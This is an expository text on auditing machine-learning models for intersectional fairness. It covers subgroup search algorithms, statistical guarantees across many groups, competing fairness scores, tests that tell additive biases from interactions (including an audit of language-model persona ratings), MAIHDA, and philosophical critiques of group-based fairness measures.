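The invented hospital could list all its combined groups on one page, but an evaluator with many more attributes could not. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of 18 yes-or-no attributes, there are 3¹⁸ possible groups, or about 387 million. With 40 attributes there are about 12 billion billion, too many for a computer to check one by one. The evaluator then needs a program that searches for badly served groups, and a way to summarise the results.

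### Kearns and colleagues' auditor

Kearns and colleagues designed such a program in the work that introduced fairness gerrymandering. It needs only each person's protected attributes, the correct answer and the model's decision, so an outsider can run it without knowing what other data the model uses. The program searches for the group with the largest weighted violation, which for false positives is

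violation = (actual negatives in the group / everyone tested) × |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in a test are actual negatives from one group. If the false positive rate is 30% for that group and 10% overall, the violation is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Small groups often have extreme rates by chance, so a search without the weighting would mostly return tiny groups. With the weighting, the number of people needed to estimate every violation grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, which is far smaller than the number of groups.

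The computation is the harder part. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. For example, a classifier might give a positive label only to Black men and white women. Guessing its decisions from race or gender alone is right half the time, but a rule that uses both is always right and identifies the groups that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no program can always find such rules in a reasonable time, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) points out that nearly all methods for correcting discrimination against subgroups assume that a program can do this search, although nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

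These proofs concern the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to predict from the protected attributes which actual negatives the model will wrongly flag. Those with a high enough prediction form the group. An evaluator can easily check whether the model treats that group badly, but if the regression finds nothing, a badly treated group may still exist.

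One experiment used data about 1,994 US communities to predict which ones had high rates of violent crime. The 18 protected attributes included the racial mix of residents and police, and the average incomes of different racial groups. In each round, one program trained a model and another searched for the group that the models so far had treated worst. The next round of training penalized unfairness to the groups found so far.

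After thousands of rounds, this produced a range of models. One with no detected violation misclassified 21% of communities, while one with a violation of 0.025 misclassified 12%. The fairest model was therefore less accurate, but it still beat always predicting low crime, which would misclassify 30%. All these figures come from the training data. Even a violation of 0.025 could mean a false positive rate 25 percentage points above average for a group whose actual negatives make up a tenth of the data. The same search found the subgroup violations in the four-dataset study by Kearns and colleagues described earlier.

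### Statistical guarantees for many groups

A search through millions of groups will find some gaps that are due to chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers guarantees both for certifying that a model performs acceptably for a group and for flagging a group when the model performs worse for it than some limit allows. The 2023 paper sets a stricter standard for certificates because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag.

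To certify groups, they use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate how much each group's gap in the new sample differs from its gap in the real data, and scale the difference for group size.
3. Record the largest difference across all groups.
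4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences stay below.

That value gives each group's margin of error. Because it comes from the largest difference across all groups, the margins hold for every group at once. An auditor can therefore choose a group after seeing the results and still rely on its margin. The method also accounts for overlap between groups such as women and Black women, which makes it more powerful than a Bonferroni correction.

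The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time with 100 or 200 records, and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600. Very small groups still get wide margins, so the auditor may be unable to certify them.

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They tested this on COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, using groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. Earlier research had found a high false positive rate for Black defendants. The new analysis traced this to younger Black defendants and also flagged nearly every other group under 25, showing a role for age that an audit by race alone would have missed.

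Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, had defended the tool using positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, so on this measure the company was right about race. But they also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, because the share for each was at least 5 points below average, meaning the high-risk label was wrong unusually often for them.

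An audit like this requires knowing whether each defendant reoffended. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a later method by Gao and Gronsbell that also includes people whose outcomes are unknown, by estimating those outcomes.

### Groups that nobody would recognise

An automated search may return a group with no familiar name, unlike the groups in the COMPAS audit. Kearns and colleagues let the search define groups by any linear rule, which adds up a person's weighted attributes and applies a cut-off. A simple rule might give one point each for being over 60, being a woman, being non-white and having a disability, and include everyone with at least two points. The group would contain older white women and young disabled Black men, but not young Black men without a disability. Rules can also have fractional or negative weights, which make the groups even harder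 to describe.

Members of such a group may have little in common except the model's errors. They probably could not bring a discrimination claim together, and no history of shared treatment explains why the model performs poorly for them. The errors are still real, and a developer can try to reduce them without naming the group.

Kearns and colleagues point out that if the search could return any set of people, anyone could accuse an imperfect model of being unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. They therefore limit the search to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe. This limit makes it less likely that a gap is due to chance, but it doesn't ensure that the group is recognisable.

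Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test data in two. The auditor uses one half to find groups that are easy to describe, for example with a decision tree, which divides people by a series of questions such as "under 25?" and "female?". The auditor then uses the other half to check whether the gaps are real. Each step has only half the data, which is a serious problem for a group of 20. An auditor who already has a strange group from a linear search can also break it into ordinary combined groups. If the errors are concentrated among older disabled women, for instance, that is the group to test on new data.

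### Five ways to calculate a single score

Developers often want one number that they can compare between models. Suppose a model is right about 860 of 1,000 people, an overall accuracy of 86% (the numbers are invented):

| Group | People | Accuracy | Gap from average | Gap × share of people | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 410 | 90% | 4 points | 0.016 | 87.6% to 92.4% |
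| Majority women | 400 | 90% | 4 points | 0.016 | 87.5% to 92.5% |
| Minority men | 170 | 70% | 16 points | 0.027 | 64.2% to 75.8% |
| Minority women | 20 | 60% | 26 points | 0.005 | 42.0% to 78.0% |

In the formulas below, m(G) is a group's accuracy, m is the overall accuracy and n is the number of people in the group.

**Largest gap from the average:** the highest value of |m(G) − m|. Minority women determine this score, which is 0.26.

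The **size-weighted gap** is the highest value of (share of people in G) × |m(G) − m| for any group G. This is Kearns and colleagues' measure, applied to accuracy. The score is 0.027 and comes from minority men. Minority women have the lowest value of the four groups.

The **ratio between groups** is scored as the natural logarithm of the highest m(G) divided by the lowest. Foulds and colleagues designed this measure to extend the four-fifths rule to combined groups. The score is 0.22 when the lowest value is four-fifths of the highest, and zero when all groups are equal. Here it is ln(0.9 / 0.6), or 0.41. If the evaluator compared error rates instead, it would be ln(0.4 / 0.1), or 1.39. Foulds and colleagues would use the larger figure because they apply their rule to every possible outcome.

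The **lowest upper bound** is the lowest value of m(G) + 1.64 × √(m(G) × (1 − m(G)) / n) across groups. This score follows the optimist's rule from Himmelreich and colleagues. It is 75.8% and comes from minority men.

**Lowest lower bound:** the same formula with a minus sign. This is the pessimist's score, 42.0%, and it comes from minority women.

Lower is better for the first three scores, and higher is better for the last two. A developer using the size-weighted gap or the optimist's score would prioritize improving results for minority men, while one using any of the other three scores would prioritize minority women.

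### How the scores meet three requirements

Himmelreich and colleagues propose that a fairness score should use one idea of fairness consistently, and should not hold small groups to a lower standard than others or reward developers for collecting less data.

| Score | Same standard for small groups | Consistent idea of fairness | No reward for less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap from the average | Yes | Yes, equality | Usually |
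| Size-weighted gap | No | Doubtful | No |
| Ratio between groups | Yes | Yes, equality | Usually |
| Lowest upper bound | Yes, formally | Yes, a minimum for everyone | No |
| Lowest lower bound | Yes | Yes, a minimum for everyone | Yes, with a suitable interval |

**Small groups.** The size-weighted gap fails this requirement. If the model in the example became wrong about all 20 minority women, the score would *improve* from 0.027 to 0.025, because overall accuracy would fall closer to the accuracy for minority men. More generally, if the permitted violation is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection.

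Foulds and colleagues make the same criticism with an example in which a model gives a positive result to 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. By rough calculation, the minority's weighted gap is 0.007 if it makes up 1% of the population and 0.175 if it makes up half, while the ratio between the two groups' rates is 8 in both cases. They accept that someone concerned with total harm might prefer the weighted version, but they argue that an intersectional measure should protect small minorities. They also acknowledge that removing the weighting loses the guarantee that results will carry over to new data. The weighted gap is therefore reasonable for directing a search, but a poor basis for declaring a model fair.

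The optimist's score formally passes because it applies the same formula to every group. In practice, a small group affects the score only if its results are very bad. In the example, minority women have the lowest accuracy but do not affect the score.

**A consistent idea of fairness.** The largest gap and the ratio measure fairness as equality, while the two confidence bounds measure it as everyone getting good enough results. Himmelreich and colleagues accept both ideas but object to measures that make exceptions, such as Molina and Loiseau's, which allows severe discrimination against a small number of people. A similar objection applies to the size-weighted gap, which in effect exempts very small groups.

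Another weakness of scores that measure equality is that a developer can improve them by making results worse for the best-served groups. If the developer lowers accuracy for majority men and women from 90% to 70%, the largest gap falls from 26 points to about 10 and the ratio score falls from 0.41 to 0.15, although nobody is better off. The pessimist's score stays at 42.0%, and the optimist's falls.

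**Collecting data.** Himmelreich and colleagues illustrate the problem with the size-weighted gap using a model that is right about 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. They then raise the group's share to 20% and give the result as 0.014, but 0.7 × 0.2 is 0.14. The correct figure makes their argument stronger, since the score becomes 20 times worse instead of twice as bad. (A larger share for the group would also lower the overall accuracy, but the weighted gap would still be about 0.11.)

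The same effect appeared in models trained on real data. As records were added from small groups alone, the weighted gap rose for all the small groups in two datasets and, at least at first, for nearly all of them in two others. When records were added from everyone, the gap stayed about the same or fell.

Kearns and colleagues define a group's size as its share of the population, which partly solves the problem. An evaluator who deliberately recruits more minority women can use their population share as the weight, so the extra data will not raise it. But the score would still hold small groups to a lower standard.

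The optimist's score also discourages data collection. If the evaluator tested 200 minority women instead of 20 and the model was still correct for 60% of them, the optimist's score would fall from 75.8% to 65.7%, while the pessimist's would rise from 42.0% to 54.3%. Unweighted gaps and ratios usually shrink with more data, since small samples tend to exaggerate differences, but they can grow if the early results happened to look too good.

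The pessimist's score meets the requirement only if the interval works for very small groups, and the simple formula above doesn't work for them. If the evaluator tested just one minority woman and the model was right about her, the formula would give a lower bound of 100%. Minority men would then determine the score, which would rise to 64.2%. A Wilson interval avoids this because its lower bound would be about 27% in the same case. In one of Himmelreich and colleagues' datasets, the group with the lowest bound contained a single person, and the bound was −11%.

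Their formulas also don't adjust for the number of groups. The lowest of 500 lower bounds will often be low by chance, even if the model works equally well for everyone. It would be better to base the pessimist's score on Cherian and Candès' margins, which hold for all groups at once.

### When equal performance is a poor sign of fairness

Three of the five scores reach their best value when a model performs equally well for every group. However, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally if the groups' data differ.

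Suppose a model uses a symptom checklist to predict whether patients have a disease. Of the patients with a clear checklist, 5% have the disease, and of those with an ambiguous one, 40% do. The most accurate prediction is therefore "healthy" for everyone, and those percentages are also the error rates for the two kinds of case. If 20% of patients in group A and 50% in group B have ambiguous checklists, the error rate is 12% for group A and 22.5% for group B. No model using only this checklist can do better in either group, even though the gap is more than 10 points. If both groups had an error rate of 22.5%, the model would be making avoidable errors in group A.

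Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual results for each group:

adjusted gap = performance for the group − performance for everyone, weighted to resemble the group

If the two groups are the same size, the overall error rate is about 17%. Weighting all patients so that half are ambiguous cases raises it to 22.5%, the same as in group B. The adjusted gap is therefore zero, and the mix of cases explains the whole difference.

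What the evaluator should match depends on why the groups differ:

| Difference between groups | What to match |
|---|---|
| Some characteristics are more common in one group, but they carry the same risk in every group | Those characteristics |
| The disease is more common in one group, but it looks the same in every group | Whether people have the disease, if the model does not use group membership |
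| The same characteristics carry different risks, or the disease looks different | Predicted risk, if the model is as accurate as possible for each group |

Matching on predicted risk tests calibration. If the model gives people a 30% risk, about 30% of them in every group should have the disease.

Evaluators rarely know for certain which row applies, but the comparisons can provide evidence. Pfohl and colleagues tested models on US census data, split by race and ethnicity. For a model that predicted income, differences in people's other characteristics explained much of the variation in performance, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly. For a model that predicted who had public health insurance, those characteristics generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

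A controlled comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose the model gets 55% of ambiguous cases wrong in both groups because the developer had too few of them to train on. Group B suffers more from these errors, but the adjusted gap is still zero because the error rates on ambiguous cases are equal. The method is also uninformative if two groups share almost no characteristics, since there is nobody suitable to compare, and this could be a particular problem for small combined groups. If the test data do not represent the people the model will serve, both the ordinary and the controlled results can be wrong unless the evaluator knows how the people in the data were selected.

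Even a gap that the data fully explain may be unfair. Foulds and colleagues argue that differences in risk or merit between groups often result from poverty, racism and other disadvantages. In their example, a model that predicts students' grades for university admissions may be accurate for every group and still penalise students whose grades suffered because of discrimination. Pfohl and colleagues likewise limit their advice to cases where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness.

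At the hospital, the software might make more mistakes in older Black women's notes because these patients take more medicines. Comparing their error rate with that of other patients whose notes mention as many drugs would show whether that is the reason. The hospital should still publish the unadjusted error rate, because that is the rate at which mistakes appear in these women's records.

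## Telling an interaction from two separate biases

The hospital's software might make the most mistakes for older Black women simply because it is less accurate for older voices and for Black patients' speech. Together, these two problems might explain the whole result. Alternatively, the software might make extra mistakes for older Black women beyond what the two problems explain. Researchers call this extra part an interaction. To measure it, an evaluator must first work out what error rate the two problems would have produced on their own.

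### Adding and multiplying

The additive prediction starts from a reference group and adds the gap for each attribute:

predicted rate = rate with only the first attribute + rate with only the second − rate with neither

In Gender Shades, an audit of products that guess gender from a portrait, IBM's error rate was 0.3% for lighter men, 7.1% for lighter women and 12.0% for darker men. If the two biases simply added, the rate for darker women would be 7.1 + 12.0 − 0.3 = 18.8%. Buolamwini and Gebru measured 34.7%, so the interaction is 15.9 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 23 points, which is wide because the interaction combines the sampling error of four rates.

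The multiplicative prediction uses ratios instead of gaps. Compared with its error rate for lighter men, IBM's error rate was about 24 times as high for lighter women and 40 times as high for darker men. Multiplying the 0.3% error rate for lighter men by both ratios gives 284%, which is impossible for an error rate. By this standard, the error rate for darker women was lower than predicted.

| Product | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women, by addition | Darker women, by multiplication | Darker women, observed |
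|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 284% | 34.7% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 34.5% |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.7% | none | 20.8% |

The Face++ result far exceeds both predictions, so it shows an interaction on either scale. Microsoft's product made no errors on lighter men, so its ratios would require dividing by zero. IBM's ratios are fragile because they depend on about one error among 385 lighter men. With ten errors instead of one, multiplication would predict 33%, slightly below the observed rate.

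The answer can even depend on whether the evaluator compares accuracy or error rates. IBM's accuracy was 99.7% for lighter men, 92.9% for lighter women and 88.0% for darker men. Multiplying the accuracy ratios predicts 82.0% for darker women, but the observed accuracy was 65.3%. IBM's performance on darker women was therefore worse than accuracy ratios predict, but better than error ratios predict. Logistic regression, which is often used for such analyses, multiplies odds and would predict an error rate of 78%, compared with the observed 34.7%.

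When each attribute makes a difference on its own, the combined group's rate cannot match both the additive and the multiplicative predictions. A claim of an interaction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale. The additive scale usually suits an audit better because it shows the interaction as a number of people. IBM's product misclassified about 16 more of every 100 darker women than the separate gaps for skin tone and gender explain.

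The starting point also affects the size of an interaction. Some researchers start from the average for everyone instead of a reference group. With IBM's error rates of 20.3% for women, 22.4% for darker skin and 12.1% overall, the predicted rate for darker women is then 30.6%, which leaves an interaction of only about 4 points. The interaction is smaller because darker women's errors already raise the averages for women and for darker skin. Interactions from two studies are comparable only if both used the same starting point.

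### A common test that mistakes addition for interaction

Many audits of language models make no such prediction and report intersectional bias when a combined group fares worse than groups with only one of its attributes. If IBM's error rate for darker women had been exactly 18.8%, the two biases would only have added up, but darker women would still have fared worse than both lighter women and darker men.

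*LLM GerryMandering*, published in November 2026, examines this test for audits that measure several outcomes at once. Suppose a language model rates a woman 3 points higher than the reference person on anxiety, and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman gets both increases. Her distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, more than for either identity alone, so the test flags an interaction even though the effects only add. The test can also miss a real interaction if the two identities shift the answers in opposite directions, because the combined group may then be close to the average.

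Auditors often add a check for statistical significance. A typical check shuffles the identity labels among the people described and repeats the calculation. Because shuffling removes every effect of identity, the check tests whether identity has any effect, not whether two identities interact.

To count false alarms, the researchers built 150 datasets from the real answers of three language models. They kept each attribute's own effect and removed all interactions, so any group a test flagged was a false alarm. The common test, which shuffles labels, flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 groups per dataset, and at least one in every dataset.

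### The additive residual test

The study's replacement compares each group with an additive prediction:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the answers about each person by adding one effect for each attribute, with no terms for combinations.
2. For each pair of identities, such as transgender and queer, average the differences between actual and predicted answers for everyone who has both. The size of this average is the group's score.
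3. Create comparison data without interactions. Keep the predictions, but randomly reverse the sign of each person's differences. A real interaction pushes everyone in a group the same way, so random reversals cancel it.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, adjust the scores for group size and record the highest score each time. Flag a real group only if its score exceeds 95% of these maximums.

On the datasets without interactions, the new test flagged an average of 0.09 groups per dataset. It raised at least one false alarm in 8.7% of these datasets, somewhat above the intended 5%. The researchers then added interactions of known size. The new test found 84% of them, while the common test, repaired with the comparison data from step 3, found 32%. The repair almost eliminated the common test's false alarms, but it still missed most interactions because it measures distance from the average.

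The gap between 84% and 32% overstates the new test's advantage, because the planted interactions copied a pattern that this test had already found in real answers. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. Another experiment shows the difference between the tests more clearly. When a small interaction pushed a group further in the direction of its separate effects, the common test found 43% of cases and the new one found 38%. When the interaction changed the answers in an unrelated way, the common test found none and the new one found 53%.

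The new test is weaker when an interaction affects only one question. It found 53% of such cases, while testing each question separately found 97%. However, almost half of the flags from separate testing were false.

The problem of scale also arises with questionnaire answers, because they are whole numbers. Suppose a model's underlying score is 2.2, two identities each add 0.2, and the model answers "3" only above 2.5. Either identity alone leaves the answer at 2, but both together raise it to 3. The answers therefore show an interaction even though the effects on the underlying score are additive. The new test raised false alarms in 20% of the datasets with rounded answers, or in 40% if flagging a group that rounding alone had noticeably shifted counts as a false alarm. The other published methods raised false alarms in at least 73% of these datasets, without counting such flags.

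The threshold in face recognition could have the same effect. If two attributes each shift the scores a little, their combination may push many more people across the threshold than either does alone. An interaction in error rates therefore doesn't prove that the software has a separate fault that affects only the combined group.

### The audit of 13 open models

For the main audit, the researchers invented 10,000 Indian personas, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste or community. Each persona appeared in a short everyday scene, such as people waiting for a ferry. The models answered 82 questions about each persona's personality, empathy, anxiety and depression, such as how much they agreed that "This person is the life of the party". The researchers screened all 738 pairs of identities shared by at least 50 personas.

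When the researchers combined the answers into nine traits, the additive residual test flagged an average of 22 groups per model (3.0%), and the common test flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine groups appeared on both lists. The additive residual test flagged 7.5% when it used the individual answers, so the number of interactions found depends on how the analyst summarises the data, even with the same models and personas.

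Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the groups but about a third of the flags. Two of these combinations, queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people, showed an interaction in all 13 models. The effects were small, and some might look favourable. On a scale from 0 to 21, a typical model attributed 0.28 points less anxiety to queer transgender personas than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the main groups still showed interactions in most models, but the drop in anxiety weakened or disappeared. Only about half of all flagged groups were flagged again with new personas, so a single flag is only tentative evidence of an interaction.

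Many combinations of caste and class had too few personas for the screening test, so screening alone would have missed the interaction between the two. The researchers also took the same personas and changed only two labels, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class. They compared the resulting interaction with the one between a minor change in age and a minor change in class, which they did not expect to interact much. The caste and class interaction was larger in 12 of the 13 models. The models attributed more conscientiousness and less extraversion to a poor Dalit persona than the separate effects of the two labels predicted.

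The personas are artificial, and the researchers assigned most attributes independently, although attributes are not independent in real populations. This produced some contradictory combinations, such as a man described as a lesbian, and a model's output may reflect the contradiction rather than the identities. None of the most consistently flagged groups was contradictory. The 13 models were also fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters. A larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed the same leading pattern and had 11 flagged groups.

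The test measures differences in how models describe people, and these need not be harmful.

### What fairness scores respond to

The scores in the previous section summarise gaps between groups, whatever causes them. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025), tested whether such scores can identify interactions. They generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions with different kinds of bias:

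| Kind of bias | Gender alone | Race alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Single | Yes | No | No |
| Multiple | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intersectional | No | No | Yes |
| Compounded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kanubala and Valera applied four scores, including Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted gap and ratios like those used by Foulds and colleagues. All four were near zero when there was no bias. They were higher for two separate biases than for an interaction alone, and highest for the compounded case. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the scores respond more strongly to additive bias.

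This ranking is less certain than their other finding, that every score rises when either kind of bias gets stronger. The ranking depends on how strong they made each bias, and there is no obvious way to match the strength of an interaction to that of two separate effects. The other finding means that a developer can use a high score to detect a gap, but not to identify its source or decide what to repair.

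Their definition also makes purely intersectional bias rarer than the name suggests, because it requires that neither gender nor race has any effect on average. In the earlier dilution example, a model was wrong about 35% of minority women and 5% of everyone else. The definition would class this as compounded bias, though most people would call it purely intersectional. Women and minority people both have higher average error rates because both groups include minority women. The dataset that Kanubala and Valera label intersectional also has these average differences, because its bias affects only one of the four groups. A case that meets the definition looks more like fairness gerrymandering, where opposite effects cancel in the averages.

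### MAIHDA

Epidemiologists use a method called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy) to separate additive effects from interactions across many groups. They first used the general approach to compare places and institutions, according to *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*. The newer version treats each combined group as if it were a place.

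*A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates MAIHDA with simulated health data on 33,000 people. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four levels each of education, income and age make 384 groups. An ordinary regression would need 371 terms to describe every interaction. MAIHDA instead gives each group its own deviation, as in the Bayesian method that Foulds and colleagues used for small groups.

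The analysis usually has two stages. The first measures how much of the variation among people lies between combined groups rather than within them. The second adds the separate effect of each attribute and measures how much of the difference between groups those effects explain. The differences that remain are the interactions.

*Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers* gives an example of the first stage. Combined groups accounted for 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider, so most of the variation was between people in the same group. The researchers then added one attribute at a time. Age explained 48.4% of the difference between groups, immigration status 17.8%, and income, race and gender between 5% and 6% each. These add up to about 82%, but the remainder is only a rough estimate of how much interactions contribute,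 because the attributes can overlap.

MAIHDA also shrinks the estimates for small groups, which *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* counts in its favor because it reduces the risk of false positives. The experiments in *LLM GerryMandering* show that this isn't enough when an analyst tests hundreds of groups. MAIHDA raised false alarms in 97% of 30 datasets of rounded answers, though it did find the three most consistent groups in at least 12 of the 13 models. It is therefore better at measuring how much groups differ overall than at proving that one particular group is unusual. Its use for judging disadvantage is also disputed. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues questioned what the results mean and Evans and colleagues defended them.

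### Whether an interaction tests the theory

Evans and colleagues argue that finding no interaction in a study does not count against intersectionality. In their view, intersectionality concerns people's experiences and the systems of power that produce them, while a regression measures the effect on one outcome. Black women may face a form of discrimination that nobody else faces, even if a regression on blood sugar, for example, shows no interaction. They therefore treat intersectionality as a framework for asking questions, not as a testable theory.

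Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), by contrast, argue in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* that some of the theory's characteristic claims are about causes and can be tested. They use causal graphs, which represent causes and effects as points joined by arrows. A researcher could use one to state that gender affects hiring differently for Black and white applicants, and then work out what the data should show if that is true.

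The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A specific claim about hiring can be false while the framework that suggested it remains useful for other questions. But the claim that a particular system treats Black women worse than the sum of its racial and gender biases is a prediction, and evidence can count against it.

A causal claim also requires more than an interaction in a table. The 15.9 points for IBM, for example, show a pattern but not its cause. Bright and colleagues also answer concerns about treating membership of a demographic group as a cause at all. Testing for a cause is easier with a language model, because a researcher can change only the identity labels in a prompt, as in the caste and class experiment.

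### When two biases only add up

Combined results matter even without an interaction. If IBM's product had been wrong about 18.8% of darker women, the additive interaction would have been zero, but the error rate for them would still have been more than 60 times the rate for lighter men and well above the rates for lighter women and darker men. Being misclassified is no less harmful to a woman when two separate biases explain the error. Crenshaw's account of intersectionality includes the case where two biases add up, which she calls double discrimination.

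Requiring an interaction before raising a concern is even riskier because whether one appears can depend on the scale. On the multiplicative scale, IBM's error rate for darker women is lower than predicted, even though its product was wrong about more than a third of them. An auditor who reported only multiplicative interactions would have missed the group with the highest error rate. An audit should therefore report the combined group's error rate first and treat an interaction as a possible explanation for it.

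### What the distinction changes for repair

If two biases only add up, a developer can work on each separately. At the hospital, better recognition of older voices would help older patients of every ethnicity, and better recognition of African American English would help its speakers of every age. Older Black women who speak it would benefit from both. Separating the biases can also help in court, since a person who faces two independent biases can bring a complaint about each, as Kanubala and Valera point out.

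When two biases interact, fixing each one separately may leave most of the problem in place. Suppose IBM and Face++ had each brought their error rates for lighter women and darker men to the rate for lighter men, while the interaction stayed the same size. The error rate for darker women would still have been 16.2% at IBM and 29.4% at Face++. These figures are only a guide to where to look, because retraining a model can also change the interaction.

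Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, used an existing method to correct eight kinds of bias, one at a time, in pictures of 26 occupations made by the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method reduced the targeted bias in most cases, but it worsened other biases in over 29% of cases. When they asked another model for ethnically diverse athletes, for example, the pictures became less balanced by gender because most of the South Asian athletes were men.

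A developer who fixes a speech recogniser or a hiring tool faces a similar risk, although this result concerns who appears in pictures, and a side effect of a repair is not the same as an interaction in error rates. Shukla and colleagues predicted side effects by changing one attribute in the prompt and measuring how the others shifted. Their predictions correlated at 0.65 with what happened after the repairs, which is good enough to help choose what to fix first but too weak to replace retesting every combined group afterwards.

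## Whether a table of groups captures intersectionality

Retesting every combined group after a repair can show that a tool now works better for older Black women, but not why it failed them before, who chose to use it on them, or whether anyone should use it at all. Those questions are central if "intersectionality" means a theory of how systems of disadvantage act together, rather than a way of cross-tabulating data. Critics in philosophy, information studies and computer science therefore doubt that equal results for every group amount to "intersectional fairness".

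### Attributes and oppression

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticises the definition behind most technical work on the subject. Under that definition, a model is intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the share of loans approved, is roughly equal for every combined group. In outline, her first argument runs:

1. Intersectionality is mainly about how forms of oppression, such as racism and sexism, work together.
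2. The definition refers only to attributes, such as race and gender.
3. A developer can therefore satisfy the definition and leave in place the oppression that caused the gap.

Kong applies this to the errors on darker-skinned women in Gender Shades. One likely cause is that face datasets contain few such women. Kong attributes this partly to crowdworkers who may think of white people and men as typical humans, companies that employ few Black women as developers, and a labour market in which underpaid workers risk a ban if they don't follow instructions. Equalising the error rates would not change any of these conditions.

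She makes the same point with Crenshaw's later work on domestic violence. In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, Gasdaglis and Madva recount two barriers that Crenshaw found. Undocumented women in the United States feared that calling the police could get them deported, and some shelters required women to speak English so that they could take part in therapy. Sorting the victims into finer groups would not have given any of them access to a shelter.

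Both premises are sound, but they show only that equal rates do not end oppression, and people who propose such measures rarely claim that they do. Foulds and colleagues, whose ratio measure is one of Kong's main examples, write that fairness also has social, political, philosophical and legal sides. Kong's own explanation also begins with a table of error rates, and part of it is conjecture, since she writes only that crowdworkers "could" have picked more white and male faces. Testing that would require counting faces by combined group. At a shelter, counting the women turned away by language and immigration status would have pointed to the English rule. Kong does not want researchers to give up categories, and she calls equalising results among combined groups "a step forward".

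### The regress dilemma

Kong's second argument is about where to stop dividing people. Evaluators cross race with gender because an average can hide harm, and that reason applies equally to the next attribute. Gasdaglis and Madva describe a 2014 experiment by Pedulla in which each participant suggested a starting salary for one of four job applicants. Participants suggested more for the straight white man than for the straight Black man or the gay white man, but not more than for the gay Black man. A comparison by race alone would have missed this pattern.

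An evaluator who accepts this reasoning can either keep dividing groups or stop somewhere, and Kong thinks both options are bad. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion groups, about three times the population of the United States, so most groups would be empty and many others would contain one person. The evaluator would then be comparing individuals, which no longer addresses race or gender. Stopping at any point may leave out people who need protection, which is the problem combined groups were supposed to solve.

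Dividing groups endlessly can harm the people it is meant to help. Gasdaglis and Madva imagine twelve Asian-American women who sue over racist sexual harassment. The employer replies that the women differ in heritage, class, sexuality and language, so no two suffered the same discrimination and they cannot sue as a group. In *Moore*, one of Crenshaw's three cases, a court used similar logic to stop a Black woman from representing women in general.

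In practice, evaluators use at least four stopping rules, and each can miss someone:

| Stopping rule | Who it can miss |
|---|---|
| Test the groups that the law names | People whom the law does not yet protect |
| Test the groups with enough data | Groups that are rare in the data because of past exclusion |
| Test the groups that the intended use suggests | Groups whose problems nobody predicted |
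| Test every group that has labels | People whom the labels leave out |

Kong herself rejects the first two rules. An evaluator who had followed the law would have ignored sexual orientation and gender identity for decades, because US law and international human rights law were slow to cover them. A rule based on the amount of data can exclude people because discrimination kept them out of the records.

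Her example of missing labels is the airport body scanner. The operator must choose "male" or "female" for each passenger, and the scanner then compares the passenger's body with the norm for that option. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is non-binary, describes setting off an alert whichever option the operator picks. Kong also cites ProPublica's reporting that the scanners are prone to false alarms over hairstyles popular among Black women, such as braids and twists. Black non-binary passengers may therefore have the highest rate of false alarms, but nobody can measure it from the scanner's records because the scanner has no category for them.

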